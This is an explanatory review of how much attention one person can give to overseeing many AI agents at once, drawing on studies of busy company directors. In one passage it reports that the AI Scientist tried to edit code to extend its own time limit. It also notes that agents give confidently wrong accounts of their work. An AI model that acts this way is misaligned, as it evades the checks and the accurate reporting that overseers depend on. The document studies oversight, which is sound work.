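# Attention limits of people who oversee many AI agents at once

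## What does overseeing many AI agents involve, and why look at company directors?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan. Software around the model carries out the plan by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and returns each result to the model, which chooses the next step. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out that the user delegates decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself.

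An overseer is the person who must notice, judge and correct what AI agents do, and a fleet is all the agents that one person or team is responsible for at a given time. Adding an agent to a fleet is easy, but the overseer has no more attention to give. There is little direct evidence on how well people oversee agents as fleets grow, especially when something goes wrong. Company directors who sit on several boards at once are in a similar situation in some useful ways, and there is a good deal of evidence about them.

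An engineer at an insurance company might run 20 agents at once, with twelve fixing faults in the claims software, five writing tests for it, and three compiling reports for the finance department. That is a large number for 2026. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and one spread small, separate jobs over 20. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, over one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, while 28.6% of the company's own staff reached five or more. People who aren't programmers use agents too. OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex their main AI tool around April 2026, according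 to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

### Four kinds of oversight work

The engineer's simplest job is approving single actions. When an agent is about to delete a folder or install a package, for example, the software halts it with an approval prompt until the engineer allows or refuses the action. Answering a prompt takes seconds, but a long task can produce dozens.

Reviewing plans and finished work takes much longer. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. They found it hard to read code they had not written, and they had to read it again after every correction because the agent might have changed something else. Looking only at the result is quicker but can mislead. In the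 laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance its answer fell within the permitted error. The researchers discovered this only when they went through the steps. Checking the steps of every task takes a lot of time. In another case Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question.

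Agents also stop and ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops on its own. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it needed a vague request clarified, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Before answering, the engineer has to work out again what that agent was doing.

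Finally, the engineer can open the log of an agent that has raised no alarm and check whether it is working normally. This is often the only way to catch a confident mistake before the task ends. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Such behaviour may not trigger an error message.

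Researchers mostly sort oversight by whether it happens before, during or after the agent's run. For an engineer with 20 agents, it matters more whether the agent or the engineer starts it. Approval prompts, finished work and requests for help arrive on the engineer's screen, but the engineer has to decide to check an agent that sends nothing.

### What a growing fleet squeezes first

Simple arithmetic largely explains why overseers drop checks on quiet agents first. Suppose each agent generates *r* minutes of prompts, questions and reviews per hour. With *N* agents, the overseer has 60 − *Nr* minutes left over, or 60/*N* − *r* minutes for each agent. If *r* is two minutes, a fleet of five leaves ten minutes per agent, a fleet of 20 leaves one minute, and a fleet of 30 leaves none. These numbers are invented, but for any *r* above zero, spare time per agent shrinks faster than the fleet grows,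 even before requests start to queue.

Overseers also have an incentive to answer waiting agents rather than check on quiet ones. A waiting agent is visibly idle, and one developer told Long and colleagues that replying late was "wasting my agent's time." By contrast, skipping a check on a quiet agent has no immediate consequence.

Developers' accounts fit this. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran. They did tend to assign small tasks that finished quickly, which made watching less necessary. But more recent evidence is similar, even though agents now run for longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and compared their habits with automation researcher Thomas Sheridan's older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial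 robots. The model includes a monitoring stage, but Park and colleagues had to add a waiting stage, in which developers turn to other agents, other work or YouTube. They then tagged passages on supervision in 30 Reddit discussions and found 366 about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may not match how they spend their time.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, gives a typical account in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic customer story. Zhou runs three or four sessions in parallel and says he will "just check in when I need to." This works as long as something alerts him when a session needs his attention.

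People tend to hand the approval of single actions over to software next. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, going from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to stepping in when it matters. That seems plausible for a person with one or two agents. It is less clear whether the strategy would work with 20, because a person has to be looking at an agent to interrupt it.

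People keep reviewing for longer, since someone usually has to accept the work before it goes into use. They also seem to take review more seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Under pressure, however, people review less thoroughly. Some of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

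Overseers can miss problems even when an agent asks for help. Questions and errors were the signals that the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues most reliably missed, and most of them ran only two to four agents at a time. A display that highlights agents in need of input helps with this. Long and colleagues built one, and the 16 developers who tried it completed work items 63% faster with it and supervised about one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The trial was small and the tasks were short, so this is only weak evidence that it is easier to help people notice a problem than to help them judge it.

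The number of agents is therefore an imperfect guide to load, the work that oversight demands of a person in a given time. The developer who ran 20 agents gave them small, isolated jobs, and three agents working on closely connected parts of one project could easily need more oversight.

### Boards and independent directors

A company's board of directors supervises its management on behalf of the shareholders. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves major decisions such as acquisitions, and oversees the accounts. Independent directors are board members who neither work for the company nor have significant business ties to it. Many have a full-time job elsewhere. *Board Composition* (2026), a summary of data from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, reports 5,204 independent directors for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. That is roughly ten per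 board.

Directors' work divides into much the same parts as the engineer's. They vote on individual transactions, review strategy and accounts, advise the chief executive when asked, and, if they have time, ask about things nobody has brought to them. Like the engineer, they work only part-time on each organisation they oversee. They also depend on the people they oversee for information, since management prepares most of what a board reads, just as the engineer relies heavily on agents' own summaries. Those summaries can be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's account of why it had done something was wrong about 10% of the time, and delivered with full confidence.

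Directors are useful to study because their load is on public record. Before its annual meeting, a US listed company files a proxy statement, which lists each director's other board seats. Spencer Stuart's figures, which Morrison (2026) also summarises in *S&P 500 Board Composition*, come from these filings. Researchers can count seats for thousands of directors over many years and compare the counts with company results. No comparable record exists for people who oversee agents. Most studies define a busy director as an outside director with three or more board seats. Companies also worry about busy directors. *Better Directors or Distracted Directors?*, by Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao, cites a 2012 survey in which three quarters of S&P 500 companies restricted the number of seats their directors could hold, up from 55% five years earlier.

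Overseeing agents also differs from overseeing companies in how quickly problems develop and how easily they can be reversed. Boards meet several times a year, and a problem may develop over months, but agents act in seconds. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. A director who misses a week because of trouble elsewhere can often catch up before the next meeting, while the engineer may return from an hour's distraction to find several tasks finished. On the other hand, the engineer can stop an agent and often undo its work, whereas no director can pause a company. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared to be irreversible.

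Directors also have colleagues, so if one of ten is distracted, the other nine may still ask the awkward question, whereas the engineer may be the only person watching. And companies choose directors for their talent and experience (37% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026 were chief executives), while the person overseeing an agent is often whoever started it. For both reasons, a decline in oversight among busy directors would suggest a larger decline among people who oversee agents alone. If busy directors showed no decline, people who oversee agents alone might still show one.

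The last difference is that many agents can fail at once. The engineer's 20 agents may all run on the same model and read the same instruction file, so one misunderstanding can produce 20 faults within minutes. Companies in different industries mostly get into trouble separately. A director on three boards therefore seldom faces this problem, and we can learn little about it from studies of directors.

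### How researchers measure the effect of a director's load

Researchers can't directly observe how closely a director is paying attention, so they look for effects on the company's value. One common measure is the market-to-book ratio. If a company's accounts show $5 billion of assets and $3 billion of debts, its book value for shareholders is $2 billion. If investors value its shares at $3 billion, the ratio is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5.

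Tobin's q is the market value of the whole company, debts included, divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Replacement cost is hard to measure, so researchers usually use the value of the assets in the accounts instead. For the same company, q is (3 + 3) ÷ 5, or 1.2. A high value on either measure may reflect good oversight, but it may also reflect a growing industry or a famous brand that the accounts leave out.

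An abnormal return is the part of a share price movement that general market movements do not explain. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 1% one day, the share would be expected to fall by 1.5%. If it falls by 4% instead, the abnormal return is −2.5%. Abnormal returns can be used to measure how investors react to a particular piece of news, such as the sudden death of a director, provided that no other important news about the company came out at the same time.

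None of these measures solves the selection problem, which is that able people receive more offers of board seats. Ferris and colleagues found that the performance of the companies on whose boards a person sits directly affects how many seats that person holds. A simple comparison of busy directors with others therefore mixes the effect of load with the difference in ability. If a heavy load lowers a company's value by 5% and the greater ability of busy directors raises it by 5%, the comparison will show no difference, and a reader could wrongly conclude that load is harmless. The comparison can also make load look more harmful than it is, for instance if busy directors tend to join large, mature companies whose market-to-book ratios are low anyway.

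Data on agents will have the same problem. People with large fleets are likely to be the most skilled users, or to have the tasks easiest to delegate. Even if an engineer with 20 agents makes no more mistakes than a colleague with three, the colleague might not be able to take on 17 more safely.

The ideal solution would be to assign board seats at random, but no company would accept that, so researchers look for natural experiments. These are outside events that change some people's load for reasons unrelated to their ability. Suppose a director sits on the boards of an airline and a food company, and the airline suddenly runs into serious trouble. The director is as able as before but has less time for the food company. Researchers can estimate the effect of the lost attention by measuring how the food company changes after the event and subtracting the change over the same period at similar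 companies whose directors had no such distraction. The estimate assumes that the airline's trouble was linked to the food company only through the director, which would be false if, for example, a recession had hurt both companies.

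## Do directors with more board seats monitor less well?

Directors with more board seats probably monitor somewhat less well, and their companies seem to earn slightly less as a result. The best evidence comes from directors who lost a seat because another company bought one of the companies they oversaw. The companies where they remained on the board became a little more profitable. Earlier studies compared busy boards with other boards and disagreed about whether a heavy load does harm, partly because researchers measured load differently and chose different companies, and partly because of the selection problem.

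### Busy boards at large companies

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, followed 508 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They used the usual definition of a busy director, someone with three or more board seats, and counted a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. About 21% of boards were busy.

Fich and Shivdasani found that the market-to-book ratio was 0.042 lower for companies with busy boards. They include debts in this ratio, so it is calculated in the same way as the Tobin's q described earlier. For the company in the earlier example, which had $5 billion of assets and shares worth $3 billion, this would mean a loss of $210 million, or 7% of the value of its shares. (The paper's conclusion gives the difference as 4.2%, but that is only right for a company whose ratio is exactly 1.) Based on an earlier estimate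 they cite, adding a ninth director to a board of eight lowers the ratio by about the same amount.

The difference in profits was small. Return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of the company's assets, was 0.24 percentage points lower with a busy board. That is $12 million a year for a company with $5 billion of assets.

Dismissals are a better measure of monitoring than company value or profits, which depend on many things besides oversight. An attentive board should be more likely to dismiss the chief executive when the company does badly. After a 50% fall in profitability relative to the industry, the probability of a forced departure rose by 3.52 percentage points when the board was not busy, but by only 0.59 points when it was. On boards made up mostly of outside directors, which ought to be the strictest, the probability rose by 6.94 points without a busy majority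 and 1.54 points with one. Fich and Shivdasani could not statistically distinguish the response of busy boards from no response.

The size of the gap is quite uncertain, however, because dismissals are rare. The sample contained only 58, and busy boards would have made about twelve of those if they had dismissed chief executives as often as other boards did.

Fich and Shivdasani found no sign in 2,314 appointments that poor results made a company more likely to appoint a busy director. This weakens the possible objection that struggling companies recruit well-known directors to help them recover, which would make busy directors look like the cause of problems they were hired to solve. Busy directors were also more likely than others to leave after poor results, which, if anything, would make busy boards look better than they are.

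Investors also seemed to think that busy directors were a problem. On 28 December 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Elaine Chao, who became labor secretary, would join President-elect George W. Bush's cabinet. She had to leave six boards, including those of Clorox, Dole and Northwest Airlines. Shares in all six companies rose, with an average abnormal return of 3.8% over two days. This is weak evidence, because investors may have hoped that a cabinet member would be useful to companies she knew. Chao was also one of the ten busiest directors of large US companies, so her departure probably mattered more than most.

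Fich and Shivdasani therefore looked at more typical cases. When 45 busy directors left boards voluntarily, the average abnormal return was 1.33%, compared with 0.90% for 198 directors who were not busy. The return was 2.2% if the departure left the board without a busy majority, and 0.7% if most of the remaining directors were still busy. They also studied directors who took an additional seat elsewhere. In the 106 cases where the new seat brought the director's total to three or more, shares in the company where the director already sat fell by about 1% on average. When the total stayed below three, there was no clear reaction.

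Generous pay for the chief executive can be another sign of weak monitoring. Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999), in *Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance*, studied 205 US companies in the early 1980s. Chief executives earned more where a larger share of outside directors were busy, after allowing for the company's size, results and risk. Core and colleagues also predicted part of each chief executive's pay from the make-up of the board and the company's ownership. Companies where this part was higher had worse results in later years, which suggests that they were overpaying rather than paying more because they needed better chief executives. Busy directors were one of twelve characteristics used in the prediction, so we can't tell how much of the later underperformance was related to them.

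### Why another study found no harm

*Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003), published three years before Fich and Shivdasani's paper, concluded that there was no case for limiting board seats. It tested whether the average number of seats per director in 1995 predicted company value in 1997, using 3,190 US companies with at least $100 million of assets. The estimated effect was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

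Ferris and colleagues also checked whether busy directors avoided work. In a random sample of 200 large companies, outside directors with three or more seats sat on more board committees than their colleagues, and those committees held 6.4 meetings a year in total, compared with 5.4 for other directors. They also report that companies facing lawsuits for securities fraud did not have busier directors than similar companies that had not been sued. The committee result is evidence against shirking, but it only shows which jobs directors had, and a director can sit on a committee without reading its papers carefully.

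Studies reach different conclusions partly because the average seat count can be a misleading measure of how busy a board is. Fich and Shivdasani illustrate this with the 1993 boards of Gannett, a newspaper publisher, and Clorox, a maker of household products.

| Company | Seats held by each outside director | Average | Share with three or more seats | Busy board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gannett | 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 | 3.4 | 40% | No |
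| Clorox | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.7 | 50% | Yes |

Gannett has the higher average because one director held nine seats. But three of its five outside directors held only one or two, so most of them presumably had time for the company. At Clorox nobody held more than five seats, yet half of the outside directors were busy. If a board works well as long as most of its members are paying attention, ranking these two companies by average seats puts them in the wrong order. When Fich and Shivdasani used average seat counts on their own data, the relation with company value was no longer statistically significant.

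The two papers also disagree about what happens when a company appoints a busy director. Ferris and colleagues found that share prices rose by 2.12% on average at 41 companies that appointed one for the first time. Fich and Shivdasani used figures from the same paper to calculate that share prices fell by 1.22% at 43 companies that already had a busy director and appointed another. One well-connected director may bring useful experience, but a board with several busy directors may lack people with time to spare. Both groups are small, though, and the second figure is inferred from published averages.

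Cashman, Gillan and Jun (2012), in *Going Overboard?*, showed that the results also depend on which companies are studied. In data from 1999 to 2008, busy boards were associated with lower company values in the S&P 500 but higher values among smaller companies. Ferris and colleagues had studied mostly smaller companies, while Fich and Shivdasani had studied only large ones.

Cashman and colleagues then compared each company only with itself in other years. This method, called firm fixed effects, removes lasting differences between companies, such as a famous brand. Fich and Shivdasani had used it, but Ferris and colleagues had not. With this method, the relation became negative for both large and small companies, even with average seat counts. When a board became busy, Tobin's q fell by about 3.8% at S&P 500 companies and 5.3% at smaller ones.

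When Cashman and colleagues pooled all the companies, the busy-majority measure no longer showed a clear effect, although the average seat count did. They also found some evidence that the relation weakened after 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened US rules on corporate accounting and oversight. Overall, the comparisons lean towards extra board seats being harmful, but the answer depends a good deal on the method.

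### Mergers that take away a seat

Comparing a company with itself over time still does not solve the selection problem. The number of board seats its directors hold changes mostly because directors leave and new ones arrive, and the new directors may be more or less able than the old ones.

Hauser (2018), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, avoided this problem by using mergers as a natural experiment. Suppose a director sits on the boards of a steel company and a hotel chain. A competitor buys the steel company and dissolves its board. The hotel chain had no part in the merger and still has the same director, who now has one fewer seat. Hauser compared companies in the hotel chain's position with others in the same industry at the same time whose directors had not lost a seat through a merger.

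When a director lost a board seat at a company in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small companies, return on assets at the director's other companies rose by about 0.3 percentage points. For the median company in the index, that is nearly $6 million of operating income. Market-to-book ratios at the director's other companies also rose. The directors became about 4% more likely to join committees on their remaining boards and about 3% more likely to chair one, which fits the idea that they had more time.

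The gains might also come from what directors learn by going through a merger, or from a takeover frightening them into working harder. Hauser found that the gains were particularly large for directors who were far from company headquarters. This suggests that time matters, because distant directors have to travel and find it harder to keep an eye on the company, so oversight takes them longer. It is hard to see why experience or fear would affect them more. Hauser also looked at bids that the buyer later withdrew, where directors experienced a takeover attempt but kept their seats, and found no evidence that the attempt itself had improved results at their other companies.

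The effect is somewhat surprising in its size. A typical S&P 1500 board has about nine members, and only one of them had gained time. Yet return on assets rose by slightly more than the whole difference that Fich and Shivdasani found between busy boards and other boards. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and companies. But we would expect this result if the earlier comparisons understated the harm done by a heavy load because busy directors tend to be more capable.

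Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the analysis on an extended sample and confirmed the main result, with increases in return on assets and Tobin's q. This makes a calculation error in the original less likely, but the replication uses the same kind of event, so it shares any weakness in the design. They also found that companies gained more when the seat their director lost was in a different industry, possibly because a director with two boards in the same industry has to follow only one set of competitors, prices and regulations. By the same logic, an engineer might find ten agents on unrelated jobs more demanding than ten on similar ones.

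Hauser's result is the strongest evidence in this section that load itself affects oversight. It also suggests that directors had not simply been neglecting their duties, since they used at least some of the extra time to do more for their remaining companies. But it is an average over directors who lost a seat, and it doesn't show whether the companies would have been better off had they originally chosen a less busy director, who might also have been less able.

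### Connections that come with a seat

A seat on another board takes up a director's time but also provides information and contacts. Brown, Dai and Zur, in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, used mergers to separate these two effects. Like Hauser, they found that companies did better, on average, after one of their directors lost a seat elsewhere. They then divided the cases by how well connected the lost board had been to other boards through shared directors.

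Companies improved most when their directors had lost seats on poorly connected boards. When directors had lost seats on the best-connected boards, company performance stayed the same or got worse. Both groups of directors had more time, but the second had also lost a valuable source of information, which cancelled out the benefit.

Directors who lost seats on well-connected boards became no better, and sometimes worse, at advising managers on investment and strategy, but directors' monitoring of financial reports improved regardless of which board they had lost. Brown and colleagues conclude that advice depends heavily on connections, while monitoring depends mainly on how busy the director is. Similarly, an engineer who runs many AI agents may learn from one agent's mistake how to write better instructions for the others, but still needs time to read what each of them has done.

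Giving an overseer more time also doesn't guarantee more oversight. Companies improved less when the director who lost a seat was a serving chief executive or finance chief elsewhere. Brown and colleagues think these directors probably spent much of the freed time on their main jobs.

### More work on a single board

The studies so far concern how many companies a director oversees, but a director can also be busy because one company requires a lot of work. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied this second kind of workload using S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. Their paper, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, is a draft of an article that later appeared under another title.

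Large companies usually have an audit committee to check the accounts, a compensation committee to set executives' pay, and a nominating committee to choose new directors. Faleye and colleagues studied boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three. More than half the boards in the sample fit this description.

These boards monitored more strictly than others. After a large fall in the share price relative to the market (one standard deviation), the probability that the chief executive would retire or be dismissed rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points on other boards. Chief executives were also less likely to be paid more than the company's size, results and risk would justify, and managers did less to adjust reported profits through accounting choices.

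Advice got worse, however. Faleye and colleagues judged it mainly by how share prices reacted when a company announced an acquisition, since boards are closely involved in such decisions. Across 776 acquisitions, returns were about 1.5 percentage points lower for boards with heavy committee work. Tobin's q was 0.11 lower, or about 5% of the average. The gap was roughly 0.12 at complex companies, which need more advice, compared with 0.02 at simpler ones. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2010), a summary of the later version, adds that companies with such boards spent less on research and obtained lower-quality patents.

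Faleye and colleagues suggest that directors expect to spend a fixed number of hours on each company. Fees and prestige may persuade them to find extra hours for another board, but an extra committee on the same board offers little additional reward, so they take the time from their other work there. The threat of lawsuits also pushes them to put monitoring first, because they are more likely to be personally liable for failures of monitoring than for poor advice.

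Keeping some directors out of committee work seemed to help. Having at least one independent director who served on none of the three committees was associated with a Tobin's q 0.086 higher, which almost made up for the loss from heavy committee work among the others. The effect came from directors who had been on the board for more than a year. Newcomers without committee duties made no clear difference.

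It's less certain that the committee work caused these differences, since companies in trouble may increase monitoring in response to a fall in their value. Faleye and colleagues tried to rule this out by using committee assignments from earlier years, and the results held, but the study had no natural experiment like Hauser's. It also found that boards on which most independent directors held three or more seats were no worse at preventing managers from adjusting profits, which fits poorly with the rest of the evidence on board seats. Brown and colleagues, whose method deals better with the selection problem, found that monitoring of financial reports improved when a director lost a seat.

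Committee work may also stop helping once directors have too much of it. *Are corporate board members too busy to do their jobs well*, an article in the *Journal of Management Studies*, reports that leadership positions and committee service can stretch directors and weaken oversight. It also found that directors on a varied mix of committees monitored better than those who specialised in one type. This is compatible with the results of Faleye and colleagues. The directors they studied served on different committees of the same company and may have understood it better for that reason.

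Strict checking could have a similar drawback for someone who oversees agents. An engineer who has to approve more of each agent's actions might have less time to plan the work or answer the agents' questions. The agents might then make fewer dangerous mistakes but spend longer on the wrong task.

### Where limits on board seats come from

None of these studies establishes a number of seats at which oversight starts to fail. Most divide directors at three seats and compare the two groups. If each extra seat did a small amount of harm, the groups would differ whether the cut-off was three or four. Hauser estimates the effect of losing one seat, which doesn't identify a safe number either.

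The cut-off of three came partly from existing guidelines. Fich and Shivdasani call it "somewhat arbitrary" and explain that it was close to the average in their sample, that earlier researchers had used it, and that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommended at most two boards. Core and colleagues took their definition from 1996 guidelines by the National Association of Corporate Directors. But they counted directors as busy only if they sat on three or more *other* boards, or six or more if they were retired, so their busy directors held at least four seats. This research therefore can't independently support a limit of exactly two, three or four, because the researchers borrowed their numbers from people who were already proposing limits.

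Fich and Shivdasani tried a more lenient rule for retired directors, counting them as busy only if they held at least six seats. The difference in company value remained about 0.04, although the statistical evidence was weaker. There may also be a threshold for the board as a whole, because each additional busy director seemed to do more harm once at least half of the outside directors were busy. That would support ensuring that enough directors have time, which is different from limiting each director's seats.

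The organisations that proposed limits in the 1990s did not agree on a number. According to Ferris and colleagues, the Council of Institutional Investors wanted directors with full-time jobs to serve on no more than two other boards, while the National Association of Corporate Directors would have allowed three or four. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, opposed limits. Today a common rule of thumb is that four boards are too many, according to *What is a busy director*, a guide from the Corporate Governance Institute. According to the same guide, major investors increasingly have policies on overcommitted directors and are likely to stop supporting them. Such policies may be sensible precautions, but the studies above give no particular reason to set the limit at four.

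The researchers are cautious about limiting board seats. Fich and Shivdasani point out that the prospect of more seats gives directors a reason to do their current work well, and Hauser says that his findings do not justify interfering in companies' choice of directors. *Busy Directors* presents a mathematical model of how directors divide up monitoring, in which shareholders can gain when a director becomes busier elsewhere, for example because colleagues more than make up for the lost attention.

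The number of seats is also a crude measure of workload. Cashman and colleagues tried measures that also accounted for the size and complexity of the companies, the number of committees and whether the director had an executive job. These explained company value about as well as the simple count did, so counting seats is a reasonable shortcut for research on thousands of companies. It works less well as a rule for one person. Cashman and colleagues cite an average of 228 hours a year per directorship in 2011. At that rate, four boards would take 912 hours, or almost 23 forty-hour weeks. A retired executive could manage this, but someone who also runs a company would struggle.

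## When one company has an emergency, what happens at the director's other companies?

The other companies usually get less of the director's attention, and they do somewhat worse as a result. Four groups of researchers studied different kinds of events, from the death of a fellow director to turmoil in an unrelated industry, and all found that the director's other companies lost value. When one director on a typical board is distracted, the company seems to lose about 2% of its value.

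The merger studies in the previous section followed directors who had permanently lost a seat. The directors in this section mostly keep the same seats, but one of their commitments suddenly needs more time. An engineer overseeing 20 agents is in much the same position when one deletes a customer database and the other 19 keep working.

### A death on another board

Suppose Maria sits on the audit committee of an airline and on the board of a food company. Another member of the airline's audit committee dies suddenly. Until the airline finds a replacement, Maria and the rest of the committee have to share the dead director's work, which leaves her less time for the food company.

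David is also on the airline's board but not on its audit committee, so his workload hardly changes, even though he has lost a colleague too. If he is also a director of a hotel chain, the hotel chain shows what would have happened to the food company if Maria had not taken on extra work.

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel made this comparison on a large scale in *Distracted Directors*. They identified 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, and found 2,551 cases in which a surviving colleague sat on another company's board. In 843 of these cases the survivor, like Maria, had served on the same committee as the person who died. They paid particular attention to the 1,084 cases that followed a sudden death, because investors may see other deaths coming and adjust the share price in advance.

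After a sudden death, companies in the food company's position had an average abnormal return of −1.55%. For companies in the hotel chain's position, the average was 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One director's extra committee work elsewhere accounts for the difference of 1.74 percentage points, or about $52 million for a company whose shares are worth $3 billion.

The losses tended to last, and the companies' later behaviour suggests that investors had reason to worry. Reported profits became a less reliable guide to how the business was doing, and chief executives extracted more pay.

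The losses were larger when the committee that lost a member was an audit committee, which probably has the most work to share out. They were also somewhat larger when the person who died was company A's chief executive (Falato and colleagues found 189 such deaths, affecting 592 linked companies). Both results are what we would expect if the extra work caused the losses.

### More ordinary emergencies

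Deaths are rare, so Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, used a much longer list of distractions. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013. Some of the distractions were personal: a serious illness or injury, or a major national or international award. The rest happened at another company where the person was a director:

- the chief executive fell ill or left
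- profits or share performance worsened relative to the industry
- the company made a large acquisition or sold a large part of its business
- regulators investigated it for financial misconduct
- it had its credit rating cut, filed for bankruptcy protection or lost its stock exchange listing.

Masulis and Zhang counted events at another company only if the director had a good reason to care about them. The director had to be an executive there, chair the committee responsible for the problem, or hold a less important seat elsewhere. The events also had to take up at least half of the financial year, or a quarter of it for illness. By this definition, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year, so a director would be distracted about once every four and a half years.

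Many of these events were not really emergencies. In about 70% of the cases with any distraction, the other company's share performance had worsened relative to its industry, and Masulis and Zhang included mild declines. The events probably did create work, since boards met more often when they occurred. But an average over all of them may understate the effect of a serious crisis.

A director's main job can also be distracting. Stein and Zhao (2019), in *Independent executive directors*, studied independent directors who were also executives at another listed company. They counted these directors as distracted when their employer's share performance was in the worst fifth of the sample. Between 1996 and 2016, about 19% of boards had at least one such director in a given year.

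In *Director Attention and Firm Value*, Wang and Verwijmeren looked at whole industries instead. Suppose a director of a software company also sits on the board of a carmaker, and car companies' share prices suddenly become much more volatile than usual. Wang and Verwijmeren assumed the carmaker would now need more of the director's time, and compared the software company with others in its industry whose directors had no link to the car industry.

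| Study | Source of distraction | Chance that the director attends less than 75% of meetings | Change in Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masulis and Zhang | Events at another company, illness or an award | 1.2 percentage points higher (the average is 2.4%) | About −2% if one director in nine is distracted |
| Stein and Zhao | Poor share performance at the director's employer | 2.04%, compared with 1.56% | −2.2% for each distracted director |
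| Wang and Verwijmeren | Turmoil in an unrelated industry | About a tenth higher | −2.3% to −3.3% at the average level of distraction |

The estimates are close, given how different the events are. Masulis and Zhang's figure of 3.8% is a percentage of the logarithm of q. Falato and colleagues found a larger effect. Stein and Zhao report that companies in their study lost between 4.6% and 7.3% in the year after the death.

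Profits also fell at the director's other companies. One distracted director lowered return on assets by just under half a percentage point in Masulis and Zhang's data, and by 0.35 points in Stein and Zhao's. Hauser found that return on assets rose by about 0.3 points when a director lost a seat elsewhere. This rough comparison suggests that a bad year at one company can reduce profits at the director's other companies about as much as an extra board seat does.

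### What goes wrong at the quiet company

Distracted directors seem to know less about the company. Masulis and Zhang found that directors who traded its shares made about 0.8 fewer trades a year when distracted, compared with a median of two. Masulis and Zhang take this to mean that the directors had less inside knowledge, but they may also have had less time to trade.

Boards also become more lenient towards the chief executive. Stein and Zhao compared companies at the upper and lower quartiles of share performance. Poor performance made a forced departure 95% more likely when no directors were distracted, but only 73% more likely when one was. The statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak, but the result resembles what Fich and Shivdasani found for busy boards. Chief executives also earned 2% more for each distracted director, mostly in shares and options.

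Stein and Zhao found that one distracted director also raised the probability of a company later having to correct its accounts because of irregularities, such as suspected fraud, from 1.7% to 2.1%. Distraction had no clear effect on corrections for other reasons, such as clerical errors or new accounting rules. This makes the result more convincing, because even an attentive board can do little about new rules.

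Masulis and Zhang used a less direct measure, the part of the auditor's fee that a company's size, complexity and risk do not explain. Unexpectedly high fees are often a sign of problems in the accounts. The unexplained part of the fee rose when more directors were distracted, but the increase was too small to matter much. Even when a third of the independent directors were distracted, the implied probability of fraud was only about 0.3 percentage points higher.

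In Masulis and Zhang's sample of 2,659 acquisitions, share prices reacted less favourably when more of the buyer's directors were distracted. A one-standard-deviation increase in distraction lowered the abnormal return by about 0.5 percentage points, most of the median return of 0.58%. Stein and Zhao found a fall of 0.27 points for each distracted director. Both pairs of researchers attribute this to distracted directors examining proposals less carefully and giving poorer advice.

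Wang and Verwijmeren, however, found that deals were no worse when directors were distracted. Companies invested 0.6% less and were, if anything, less likely to announce an acquisition. They did not catch up once the directors' attention returned, so managers had probably not been waiting for approval. Wang and Verwijmeren conclude that managers take things easy when nobody is pressing them. But it is hard to see how such a small fall in investment alone could reduce a company's value by 2% or 3%.

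We therefore can't say exactly what managers do when a director is occupied with another company. AI agents have different weaknesses from managers, so these failures may not carry over to them. The shift in the overseer's attention is more likely to carry over.

### Where the attention goes

Directors in Wang and Verwijmeren's attendance data apparently moved their time from their quiet companies to the one that needed it, rather than doing less work everywhere. When an industry was in turmoil, they became less likely to miss meetings at companies in that industry and more likely to miss them at their other companies.

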